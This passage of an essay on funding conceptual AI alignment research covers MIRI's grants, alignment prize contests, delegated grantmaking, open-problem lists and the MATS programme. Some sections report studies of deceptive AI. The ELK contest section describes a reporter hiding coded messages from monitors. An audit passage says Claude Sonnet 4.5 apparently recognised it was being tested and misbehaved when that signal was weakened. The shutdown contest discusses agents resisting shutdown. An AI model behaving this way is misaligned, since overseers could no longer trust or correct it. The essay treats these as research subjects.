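The $14.6 million in grants was for general support and also paid for workshops, internships and the private programme that failed, so it can't be treated as the cost of testing agent foundations alone. MIRI's annual budget rose from about $2 million in 2016 to a projected $6.4–7.4 million for 2020, and its own leaders judged progress too slow. This could mean that agent foundations was very hard and that the grants gave it a fair trial. Soares, however, liked to compare MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory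 journals, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. A few years of funding would be a poor test of research like that, but supporters of any unproductive programme could make the same comparison.

There is better evidence that MIRI caused some of the trouble itself. Open Philanthropy complained of undiplomatic communication, unprofessional behaviour and little contact with mainstream machine learning. Soares conceded that the paper on delays used stranger notation than it needed, and that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper left out the connection to AI. He later wrote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining their work. Outside critics had found the gaps in the proof, but the secrecy policy then cut off much of that kind of criticism. Clearer papers would have made the research easier to judge, but probably wouldn't have satisfied the advisers,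 who mainly doubted whether the research would matter for real AI systems.

A third possibility is that MIRI's retreat gave the questions a worse reputation than they deserved. MIRI stopped because it expected too little time before dangerous AI arrived, which is no evidence that the questions were confused or unimportant. Kosoy's continuing work is a reason not to dismiss them. It is less clear that the retreat caused the bad reputation, because the funder already doubted their relevance in 2016, long before it set a high bar for agent foundations in its 2025 call. If those doubts were sound, MIRI's change of course only confirmed them.

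With only one grantee, these explanations can't be separated. If Open Philanthropy had also paid a group with closer ties to universities to study the same problems in public, comparing the results would have helped show whether the difficulty lay with MIRI or with the questions. The grants do show that a funder can support hard-to-evaluate work for years if it trusts the people doing it. But that support was fragile for the researchers, who depended on one institute's strategy as well as the funder's patience. MIRI at least had proofs, and its logical induction paper won over a sceptical expert. A group studying what AI systems should value would have faced the same doubts about relevance without such a paper to show.

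## Prizes, contests and delegated grants for conceptual work

A funder that can't judge conceptual research in advance can reward good work after publication, run a contest on a stated question, or let someone it trusts choose the grants. These are alternatives to supporting an institute on trust, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI.

With a retrospective prize, researchers bear nearly all the risk, because they work unpaid and may win nothing. Contest entrants also work unpaid, but the organiser shares the risk by committing money to a question that may turn out to be badly chosen. In both cases judges can read the finished work, though they still have to decide whether its argument matters. Delegated grants pay researchers in advance, so the funder bears the risk of failure. The funder has to assess the person who chooses the projects rather than each project.

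### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to the end of 2018, with money from Paul Christiano. They wanted "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas", and a blog post counted as much as a paper. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) called the first round a success. They had planned to give away $5,000 but gave $15,000 because the entries were better and more numerous than they had hoped, though interest fell after that round.

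| Round closed | Entries | Prizes | Total | Average payout per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended the AI Alignment Prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. One commenter thought the number of entries would have settled by itself, since fewer entries mean better odds for each entrant. The average payout rose more than fivefold, but the organisers often raised the total after reading the entries, so entrants couldn't count on the higher payout. Slepnev thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He doubted that ten times the money would help, because it would mostly attract bad entries.

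Some readers had stopped entering because the winners seemed to be professionals who would have done the work anyway. The same complaint had come up in the second round, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to a 67-page paper that Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter apparently already had in progress. A reply, evidently from Christiano, defended the award. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he pointed out that if judges paid only for work that the prize had caused, every winner would have to make their work look that way.

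The prize did make a difference to at least two winners. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had left his essay on how optimising a measure goes wrong about 20% written for months. He said he would probably not have finished it without the prize, and that the prize started him writing in public. Vanessa Kosoy, who is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, said that without the prize she would have written the essay on her research agenda much later or not at all. Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded her essay $7,500, mainly because it explained why she works on the problems she does, concretely enough for others to disagree.

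The prize also went to research on values. Stuart Armstrong won $3,000, partly for a proposal on how to resolve human values that are incomplete or under-defined. The judges had no published scoring scheme and could reward part of an idea. They gave John Maxwell $2,000 for some "intriguing" philosophical points in a proposal they did not otherwise like.

### A contest decided by counterexamples

Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran a much larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on. In ARC's standard example, an AI system called the predictor receives a camera feed of a vault and forecasts what the camera will show. Its developers also train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, such as whether a diamond is still there.

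Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" reports the information inside the predictor. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, but people can't correct the wrong answer because the picture fools them. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator.

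The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the contest as a game in which an entrant proposes a method and ARC's staff try to describe a possible world where it fails. The staff had already listed nine awkward features such a world might have, for instance that simulating a human takes far less computation than translating honestly. An entrant would win at least $5,000 if the staff needed a counterexample outside this list to break the method. A promising idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000.

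Several entrants noticed that two vaults can look identical on video when only one contains the diamond. The direct translator answers differently in the two cases and the human simulator doesn't, so the entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC replied that a human simulator could vary its answers at random, a counterexample that was already on the list. The best of these entries received an honourable mention worth $1,000.

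Others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could then hide a code in its answers. With 20 yes-or-no questions on which people have no opinion, it could send any of about a million (2²⁰) messages. ARC thought such channels would nearly always exist, so these proposals again earned an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the code by requiring short answers that were consistent with one another. To break this version, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide messages in consistent details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC in effect judged methods by how much it had to assume to break them, and this extra assumption was substantial enough for these entries to win prizes.

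The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised its staff, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The contest therefore produced few ideas new to ARC for the money, though ARC had said that a major purpose was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute. Newcomers could evidently do this quickly. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and so could not win, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000 after 20 to 30 hours of work, without having written any code of his own.

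The method still relied heavily on the judges' discretion. They admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They were unsure whether to count one counterexample as new, because it had the same structure as a listed one but wasn't technically the same. Judges also needed to know exactly what a method did before they could look for a counterexample. One entrant insisted that nobody had broken their proposal. A judge conceded that ARC might have misunderstood it and asked for pseudocode, then found that even the clarified version omitted details that would lead to "totally different behavior".

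A critic objected to requiring that a method work for every possible model, arguing that this excludes the most promising solutions, which have to assume something about the model's structure. Mark Xu of ARC still put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three. A later reviewer considered the problem unsolved but valued the contest for showing how quickly such research moves.

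Judges also have to decide whose idea it was. ARC gave David Dalrymple $5,000 for a proposal made before the contest. As he explained in a comment on Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he thought he would have been half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit by Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing by himself. If he comes second, he raises the chance of success from half its final level to all of it:

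½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

Dalrymple therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of his prize, and believed that it did.

### Two questions and a disputed panel

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests that closed in May 2023, mainly for people who had never done alignment research. One was about goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about designing a powerful AI system that lets people shut it down. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be far smaller. They chose seven winners from 118 submissions and gave them $61,000 in total, with no winner receiving more than $16,000. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest.

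The organisers said they would have preferred precise criteria but couldn't write them because nobody had defined these problems well enough. An early version of the rules, which they later replaced, gave 25% of the marks for understanding a core problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed it and 25% for explaining its limitations. An entrant could score well on all three without being right. Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the main proposal in an $11,000 entry by Thane Ruthenis wasn't "particularly promising", but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. That is a reasonable basis for a prize meant partly to find researchers.

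Judges had firmer ground in the shutdown contest. Elliott Thornley won the top prize with two theorems about when an agent will try to cause or prevent its own shutdown, and a proposal for avoiding both. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two sensible requirements conflict. One is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the action with the higher expected value. The other is that if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it. Some invented numbers show the conflict:

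| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because shutdown is equally likely and A has the higher expected value. It must prefer B to C, because B is better in both outcomes. For the same two reasons, it must prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle. No design can meet both requirements in every situation, and a reader can confirm this without any view on how AI will develop. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to be a useful test for other people's proposals.

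The smallest final prize went to Paul de Font-Reaulx, whose paper was the closest of the winners to value-specification research. De Font-Reaulx argued that people can predict each other's preferences because human values form a hierarchy, in which people want some things because they lead to others. An AI system could use the same structure to predict what people want in cases nobody has considered. Wentworth called this idea novel but said the paper had little technical development.

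Some machine-learning researchers objected to the judges before the contest closed. One counted only one first-author paper at a top conference among the four judges. He expected colleagues to conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. Another critic, who had published on corrigibility, associated two of the judges with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat modest proposals. He considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved and wanted essays on how to make companies use the solutions. The organisers answered that they had picked some of the few people who had thought hard about the questions, and when a question is obscure, those people are often the ones who posed it.

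### What became of the winners

None of the organisers seems to have published a follow-up on whether the winners stayed in the field, but some clearly did. According to the Alignment Research Center, Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award in an early batch of latent-knowledge prizes. He now leads an alignment research team at Anthropic. Alexander Turner developed his first winning idea for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, working five to ten hours a week in his spare time while doing research on molecule design. CHAI (2019) described him as a former intern when it reported his second win.

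Garrabrant and Kosoy, however, were already at MIRI when they won. These examples are also biased towards success, because a winner who left the field is harder to trace than one who runs a team. Marks moved from a theoretical contest to a job in which he defends practical tests, the opposite of what the skill-building claim predicts.

After the last round, Slepnev decided that a competition was poorly suited to beginners because they need gradual rewards, and he suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Small grants are closer to such a subsidy than prizes are.

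### Letting someone else choose

The Long-Term Future Fund paid many individuals in advance. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. The fund published a list of fictionalised borderline cases, including a six-month stipend for independent safety research. The fund's managers mostly did research or ran organisations and made grants on the side.

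EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that full-time grantmakers rarely develop "deep" models of a subject, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas with low status. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, thought the field needed more grantmakers. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team, will typically make grants of less than $150,000 and expects most of them to achieve little. It is mainly interested in founding new organisations and will consider work on "flourishing futures" only as a small minority of its grants. EA Funds calls the LTFF highly impactful, but it is judging its own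 fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, appoints "recommenders" who estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the results. Giving recommenders separate budgets lets one of them fund a project that would be rejected if their estimates were averaged. Suppose two recommenders each have $100,000 to allocate between a theory project that needs $60,000 and an evaluation project. The first thinks a dollar does 5 units of good for theory and 3 for evaluation, so theory gets its $60,000. The second puts the figures at 0 and 3 and gives theory nothing. If the fund averaged their estimates before allocating the money, theory would score 2.5 against evaluation's 3 and get nothing.

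The 2025 round had three groups of recommenders, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, plus an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's figures. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations, including these:

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth's research | $108,000 | $120,000 | – | $30,000 | $258,000 |
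| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | – | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $43,000 | $161,000 | – | $40,000 | $244,000 |
| CORAL, Kosoy's laboratory | $47,000 | $71,000 | – | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| PIBBSS, which trains researchers from other disciplines | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | – | – | $1,014,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies human values | – | $33,000 | $116,000 | – | $149,000 |

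The first four recipients, all theorists or groups of theorists, account for about 3.6% of the round. The choice of recommenders can greatly affect how much a group receives. PIBBSS, for example, got nearly all its money from one track and nothing from the averaged recommender. However, $994,000 of PIBBSS's total was a matching pledge, which it could claim only if it raised money from other donors. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

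A new platform, Lightcone Commons, now uses the same process for several donors. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round in 2026 and pays evaluators 2% of what they recommend. An evaluator who recommends $3 million in grants would earn $60,000, as much as the AI Alignment Prize paid all its winners combined. Mowshowitz, who helped run that prize and has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he will be an evaluator. Soares has also both judged a contest and served as a recommender. Delegation moves the decision to people who know the subject, but there are few of them, and the same people fill these roles repeatedly. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement wrote that many grantees will be the evaluators' friends or former colleagues.

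Manifund uses regranting, the simplest form of delegation, which needs no committee. In 2026 Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure also ran a 12-week accelerator for for-profit companies. A company soon learns whether anyone will buy its product, but conceptual researchers have no comparable evidence to offer. Delegates' knowledge is also limited. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander reports funding 42 of 654 applications and rejecting some good ideas because the evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth.

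### Whether more money makes a field worse

Wentworth has argued that a large amount of money given out without careful selection could damage alignment research. He was discussing government funding, which he would rather do without. In his view, a field's typical researchers, rather than its best, decide which work succeeds, and he blames this for the many popular findings in psychology that failed to replicate. New money would attract people whose projects have little to do with the real problem. They would soon be the majority, set the standards for success and advise the next round of funders. Good work would still exist, but newcomers and donors would have trouble finding it.

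A bigger prize can lower the share of winning entries that are good by attracting more poor ones. Suppose a contest gets 20 good entries and 80 poor ones, and its judges accept 90% of the good and 10% of the poor. They choose 18 good entries and 8 poor ones, so 69% of the winning entries are good. If a bigger prize attracts ten times as many poor entries, the same judges choose 18 good and 80 poor, and the share falls to 18%. If those winners become the next judges, judging standards fall as well.

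One critic replied by pointing to France, where the state pays for an unusually large number of permanent academic posts and mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States. The critic argued that secure jobs let able people follow their own judgement, and doubted that private safety funders look much beyond superficial markers. Someone else objected that mathematics is the wrong comparison because readers can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper may contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

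Both points are sound, and together they narrow Wentworth's claim. In the example above, judges who never accept a poor entry would simply have more entries to read. More money is therefore fairly safe for formal theory and riskier for conceptual research. Wentworth was unsure whether money given indiscriminately would do net harm if it did not also speed up AI capabilities. The danger also seems small at the present scale of conceptual funding, where a well-known theorist receives $258,000 a year after an elaborate review.

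### Making a conceptual question judgeable

A funder can judge conceptual work by whether it changes the funder's own views. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) describes $225,000 in prizes for essays with new considerations that could influence the funder's views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's staff could tell whether an essay had changed their minds, but that test rewards persuasive writing and depends on what they believed beforehand.

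ARC found a better measure by restricting its contest to questions with an unambiguous answer. A reporter fails if it says the diamond is in the vault after a thief has taken it. Entrants could dispute whether training would produce such a reporter, but not whether it was a bad one. ARC also published its counterexamples, so people could test their ideas before submitting them. It promised to announce any counterexamples it added during the contest, and it paid for new counterexamples as well as new methods.

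Someone could run the same kind of contest on Szabo and Modgil's question of how a robot should weigh ethical theories. The organiser would publish a list of hospital cases and formal conditions, and entrants would propose rules for setting the weights. Judges could quickly find the rules that break a condition. But Szabo and Modgil's own framework breaks the weak Pareto principle, and they defend it anyway, whereas nobody would defend a false report about a diamond. The organiser would have to declare some conditions binding, and would already be taking a side on the question of values by doing so.

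The organiser could avoid this by offering prizes for showing what a set of values implies, instead of for arguing which values are right. An entrant might prove that no rule meets all the conditions on a list, as Snyder did for shutdown, or find a case where following a popular rule leads to a result its defenders reject. Judges with opposing moral views could agree that the entrant had succeeded.

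## Lists of concrete open problems as a way into the field

A newcomer without a mentor or a grant can pick an entry from a list of open problems and start work. Unlike a contest, which pays for answers to one question, a list usually offers no money. A useful entry includes a question, a method, a first step that takes days instead of months, and a way to recognise success. Nearly every list has questions, but the other three are less common.

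Dario Amodei and five colleagues wrote the best-known early list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in 2016. They described five ways a cleaning robot might go wrong. For instance, it might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or disable its camera because its developers reward it for seeing no mess. They also proposed experiments. To test for the vase problem, a researcher could simulate a simple room, train an agent to move a block across it, and check whether the agent avoids breakable obstacles that nobody told it about. A student can build such a room in a few days. Four of the six were also the technical advisers who doubted in the same year that MIRI's problems were crucial for safety.

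### One problem in one day

In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, began publishing 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained neural networks use. He rated the problems by difficulty from A to D. A beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, a B problem would take several weeks, and a C problem might fill a three-month internship. A D problem was only a rough idea that someone would first have to turn into a project. Nanda said he had concentrated on problems where it was easiest to make progress, and had left out many important ones that were less concrete.

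Problem 3.5, rated A, is to find out how a small network computes the larger or smaller of two whole numbers. A student could start with finding the larger number. In a free online notebook, they would generate all 4,096 pairs of numbers from 0 to 63, set a fifth aside for testing, and then train a network with a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight to give each item in the input.

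A natural guess is that the head gives each number a score that rises with its size, then copies the number with the higher score. If the scores of a and b are s(a) and s(b), the share of attention on a is

e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b))

Suppose 41 scores 3 and 17 scores 1. The head puts 88% of its attention on 41 and 12% on 17, and the network outputs 41. If the guess is right, the network should output 17 when a student swaps the two shares by hand and changes nothing else. If the swap makes the network output the smaller number in nearly all the test pairs, the guess has passed a serious test. If the network still outputs 41, it uses some other method, and the student finds this out the same day.

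Such guesses are often wrong. Nanda had trained a network to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, and unexpectedly found that it used trigonometry. He considered these exercises less exciting than other parts of the list but a great place to practise.

### Who took the problems up

Jay Bailey made a public tracker, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people can sign up for a problem or link to finished work. Of its first 98 problems, 20 have a link to complete or partial work.

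| Nanda's rating | Problems | With linked work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Harder or mixed | 85 | 11 | 13% |

These counts are rough, because some people never report what they did and some of the linked papers may come from researchers who had never seen the list. But the gap is large, and it suggests that most people who used the list chose the problems likely to give the quickest results. In 2024 one person signed up to find a topic for a bachelor's thesis, and another needed a project for a BlueDot course. People were still signing up in May 2025, ten months after Nanda had called the list out of date.

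A few of those involved went on to larger projects. Bart Bussmann signed up for a beginner problem in May 2023 and later helped to develop an improved version of the most popular interpretability method of the time. Problem 3.5 links to a notebook that extends it to a list of numbers, and to Jason Gross's work formalising the result in Coq, a program that checks proofs. Mendel later gave Gross and another researcher $1 million for software verification. Gross was already an expert on proof software, so the problem probably gave him a new use for his skills more than it trained him.

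The field grew quickly in these years, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast. Nanda's list wasn't the only cause, since he also wrote free software and tutorials and supervised many beginners. Beginners without such help can struggle. After six months in interpretability, Daniel Tan thought himself reasonably competent but hadn't got very far, and he decided to step away. He blamed, among other things, a shortage of mentors and collaborators and his own "mediocre research taste".

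Others have made the exercises easier to start and to judge. *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* borrows a format from computer security. Participants have to recover hidden text from a model. Anyone can recognise the text, so an outsider can tell whether a participant has the skills. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* provides a trained network and a starter notebook with each monthly puzzle. One puzzle is to explain how a network finds the largest number in a list, which is close to problem 3.5 except that the network is already trained.

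### A precise measure of the wrong thing

By July 2024, Nanda thought his list was missing sparse autoencoders, which he considered one of the most interesting subjects in the field. A language model's internal activity at any moment consists of thousands of numbers, most of which mean little by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few "latents" from a very large set. Researchers hoped each latent would stand for a concept people can understand. They compared autoencoders by how few latents they needed and how closely the result matched the original numbers. Both measures were easy to compute, so a team could quickly show that its version beat the last one.

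In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in Nanda's team tested whether the method helped with a task that people outside interpretability cared about. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples of unfamiliar kinds.

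The probe was nearly perfect on both the training data and the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used one latent couldn't fit the training data, and one that used about 20 could but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders, though the latents had helped it find flaws in its own dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders on such tasks.

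In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalised the lesson. It says the team made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have progressed much faster by measuring success on useful tasks. A perfect match to the original numbers would have been fantastic, but the team did not know how useful a slightly better match was. The team now chooses a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then a "proxy task" on today's models that shows whether it is getting closer to that goal. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

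Their main example is an Anthropic audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When researchers weakened its internal signal for being tested, using a direction they computed from a single pair of prompts, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this simple method.

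The team also stopped favouring toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. Projects on them now need an unusually convincing goal and test. Most of the problems people had taken up from Nanda's list involve these small models. These problems may still be good practice, but a newcomer who wanted to contribute to the team's current research would have to move on from them quickly.

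The work on autoencoders was very easy to assess, with agreed scores, fast results, software to share and plenty of qualified reviewers. Wentworth could fairly call it searching under the streetlight. But the team found its mistake within about two years by running another measurable test, and someone with a mistaken argument about what AI should value has no comparable test to run.

Some researchers think the team overcorrected. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and a commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. The team conceded that it might be giving up breakthroughs for quick wins, but still wanted more researchers to be pragmatic because, in its view, most prefer to follow their curiosity anyway. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the original aim of fully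 understanding neural networks and points to simpler and more faithful explanations of how they compute. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* applies the structural-bias claim to interpretability, one of the most measurable parts of the field. It argues that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, the projects that survive will be those that do so, whether or not they produced understanding.

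### Current lists for experimenters

Newer lists have more authors and often a funder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) combines the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, compiled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

Open Philanthropy's guide to its 2025 call for proposals also works as a list of open problems. It was offered to technical people getting started in alignment and contains hundreds of links and about a hundred example projects. One project is to take a published case in which a model seems to deceive its supervisors and change parts of the input one at a time to see what triggers the deception. A beginner can start by rerunning the published case. One commenter who helps people move into the field gives them the guide to help them think about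 which experiments they would like to run, or learn to run. The call closed in April 2025, but the guide is still useful to people without that funding.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists research directions and offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. One direction is to train a model so that its defensive computer security skills improve more than its offensive ones. The company suggests measuring both improvements. If defence rises from 40 to 60 points and offence from 30 to 38, defence gains 12 points more than offence. But the training may only have hidden the offensive skill. If an attacker can raise offence to 55 with a little more training, offence gains 5 points more than defence.

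Another direction is safeguards that survive further training, where the company would also welcome proofs that some goals are impossible. But credits mainly pay for computation, so they would help someone who wants to test how a model behaves but be of little use to a philosopher who needs six months to think.

### Wei Dai's lists

Wei Dai wrote *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) because he thought philosophers might be staying away from alignment, unaware that it had problems they could work on. His questions include how to settle debates in decision theory, how to share the benefits of advanced AI fairly, what counts as correct philosophical reasoning, and how an AI should combine its users' preferences. Most entries are one or two sentences long and don't suggest a method, further reading or a way to recognise success. A forum moderator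 who promoted the post asked for more detail on each point to help philosophers who wanted to get involved.

Other readers disagreed about which questions belonged there. One had an almost entirely different list and wanted philosophers to clarify what it means for a system to have goals. Wei Dai was puzzled, because he thought economists already had a useful definition. Another commenter argued that philosophers had long ago reached an unwelcome answer to some of the questions: no ethical theory can be rigorously shown to be correct. More work on those questions, the commenter argued, would only frustrate people. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether toy problems are worth solving, but they don't doubt that a student can investigate how a network sorts a list.

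There is little evidence that the list led to new research. Someone with a philosophy doctorate did tell Wei Dai privately that they hadn't realised their background could help. But a philosopher who now works on AI safety full time told him that they had seriously considered such questions and chosen other work. They estimated that working on each question would mean reading at least ten papers and probably writing a book that few people would finish, without reaching a confident answer. They also thought AI researchers had little interest in the results. Another philosopher, who was writing short analyses of AI scaling, said he worked far better when he could see how to approach a problem and had readers whose objections led him to the next piece.

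Wei Dai's second list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), indexes his earlier posts, so a newcomer can start by reading those. It covers philosophical problems, flaws in particular alignment proposals, ways AI could corrupt or manipulate people, and questions of strategy. Its aim is also more modest, since he now wants philosophers to begin by making such problems clear to AI researchers, company leaders and the public rather than by trying to solve them. He still found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about the length of the list. One commenter asked whether AI could be made better at philosophy faster than at everything else, but doubted it because philosophy depends on general skills such as reasoning precisely and noticing confusion.

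| List | Method | First step | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and others, 2016 | Possible approaches to each problem | Build a small simulation | The agent avoids the harm |
| Nanda, 2022 | Tips, tutorials and software | Train or load a small network | A prediction about the network comes true |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Related work for each area | Often an existing experiment to extend | Criteria for each area |
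| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Mostly training and testing models | Sometimes a specific experiment | Often a specific test |
| Wei Dai, 2019 | None | None | None |
| Wei Dai, 2025 | Explain the problem to others | Read the linked posts | Decision-makers recognise the problem |

### A first month on a question about values

Suppose a student chooses Wei Dai's question of how an AI should combine its users' preferences. The first week could go to reading economists and philosophers on voting and welfare, who have already proved that many attractive conditions conflict. In the second week the student could construct small cases where popular rules disagree. For example, three flatmates might ask a shared AI assistant to book one holiday, and rate the options from 0 to 10:

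| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| City | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 | 2 |
| Mountains | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Most of the flatmates prefer the beach, the city gives the highest total satisfaction, and the mountains are best for the least satisfied flatmate. The student now has a precise case in which three rules disagree.

The easiest way for the student to spend the rest of the month is to give a language model 200 such cases and record which rule best predicts its choices. This would produce a number and a short paper that any machine-learning researcher could review. But the paper would only describe how one model behaves, which doesn't answer Wei Dai's question about what the AI should do.

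The student could also study what happens when people exaggerate. If Ana and Ben both claim to rate the beach at 10, its total rises to 20 and it beats the city. Adding up ratings therefore rewards dishonesty, and the student could try to prove which rules avoid this and which other desirable properties they lack. This is formal theory, but it bears on Wei Dai's question because it gives someone who favoured the highest total a reason to reconsider.

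Google DeepMind suggests that a proxy task is good only if success would persuade you that you had come closer to the goal. The finding about exaggeration passes this test. The survey of a model's choices mostly fails it, although a developer who had already chosen a rule could use the survey to check whether the model follows it.

A newcomer can therefore work out in small steps what a moral rule leads to, without changing the question. The last step is to choose between the consequences, and the method doesn't help with that. The philosopher who turned down Wei Dai's questions pointed out that population ethics and decision theory already have proofs that every possible answer has some unpleasant implication, and that philosophers differ over which implications they accept. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to get his colleagues to agree about ethics, and convinced very few of them.

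Sometimes the question itself should change, as in Wei Dai's view of decision theory. He thinks many decision theorists ask which theory best fits people's intuitions about human choices. For alignment, he would rather they asked what would happen if an AI followed each theory, and whether people would prefer the result. He also suggested that philosophers point alignment researchers to relevant results from mainstream philosophy. A student could summarise those results for one question in a month, then ask an alignment researcher whether the summary had changed any plans.

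The philosopher was more hopeful about leaving the hardest questions to future AI assistants, which could list every position, the objections to it and the replies. Each entry in this map of arguments would be a small task that someone could check. Wei Dai answered that the map would grow exponentially. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 of them. He added that philosophers who have read the same arguments already reach different conclusions, so people who had the map could still choose wrongly.

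## How the MATS programme selects and places researchers

A student who takes a question from a public list still needs someone experienced to tell them whether an answer would matter. Training programmes such as MATS provide mentors for this. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Its name used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, but the programme still has a theory track.

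### Twelve weeks, then up to a year

The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, mostly in Berkeley or London. Research managers check on the fellows' progress and help when a project stalls. MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
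|---|---|---|---|
| Start | June | 28 September | 19 January |
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | – |
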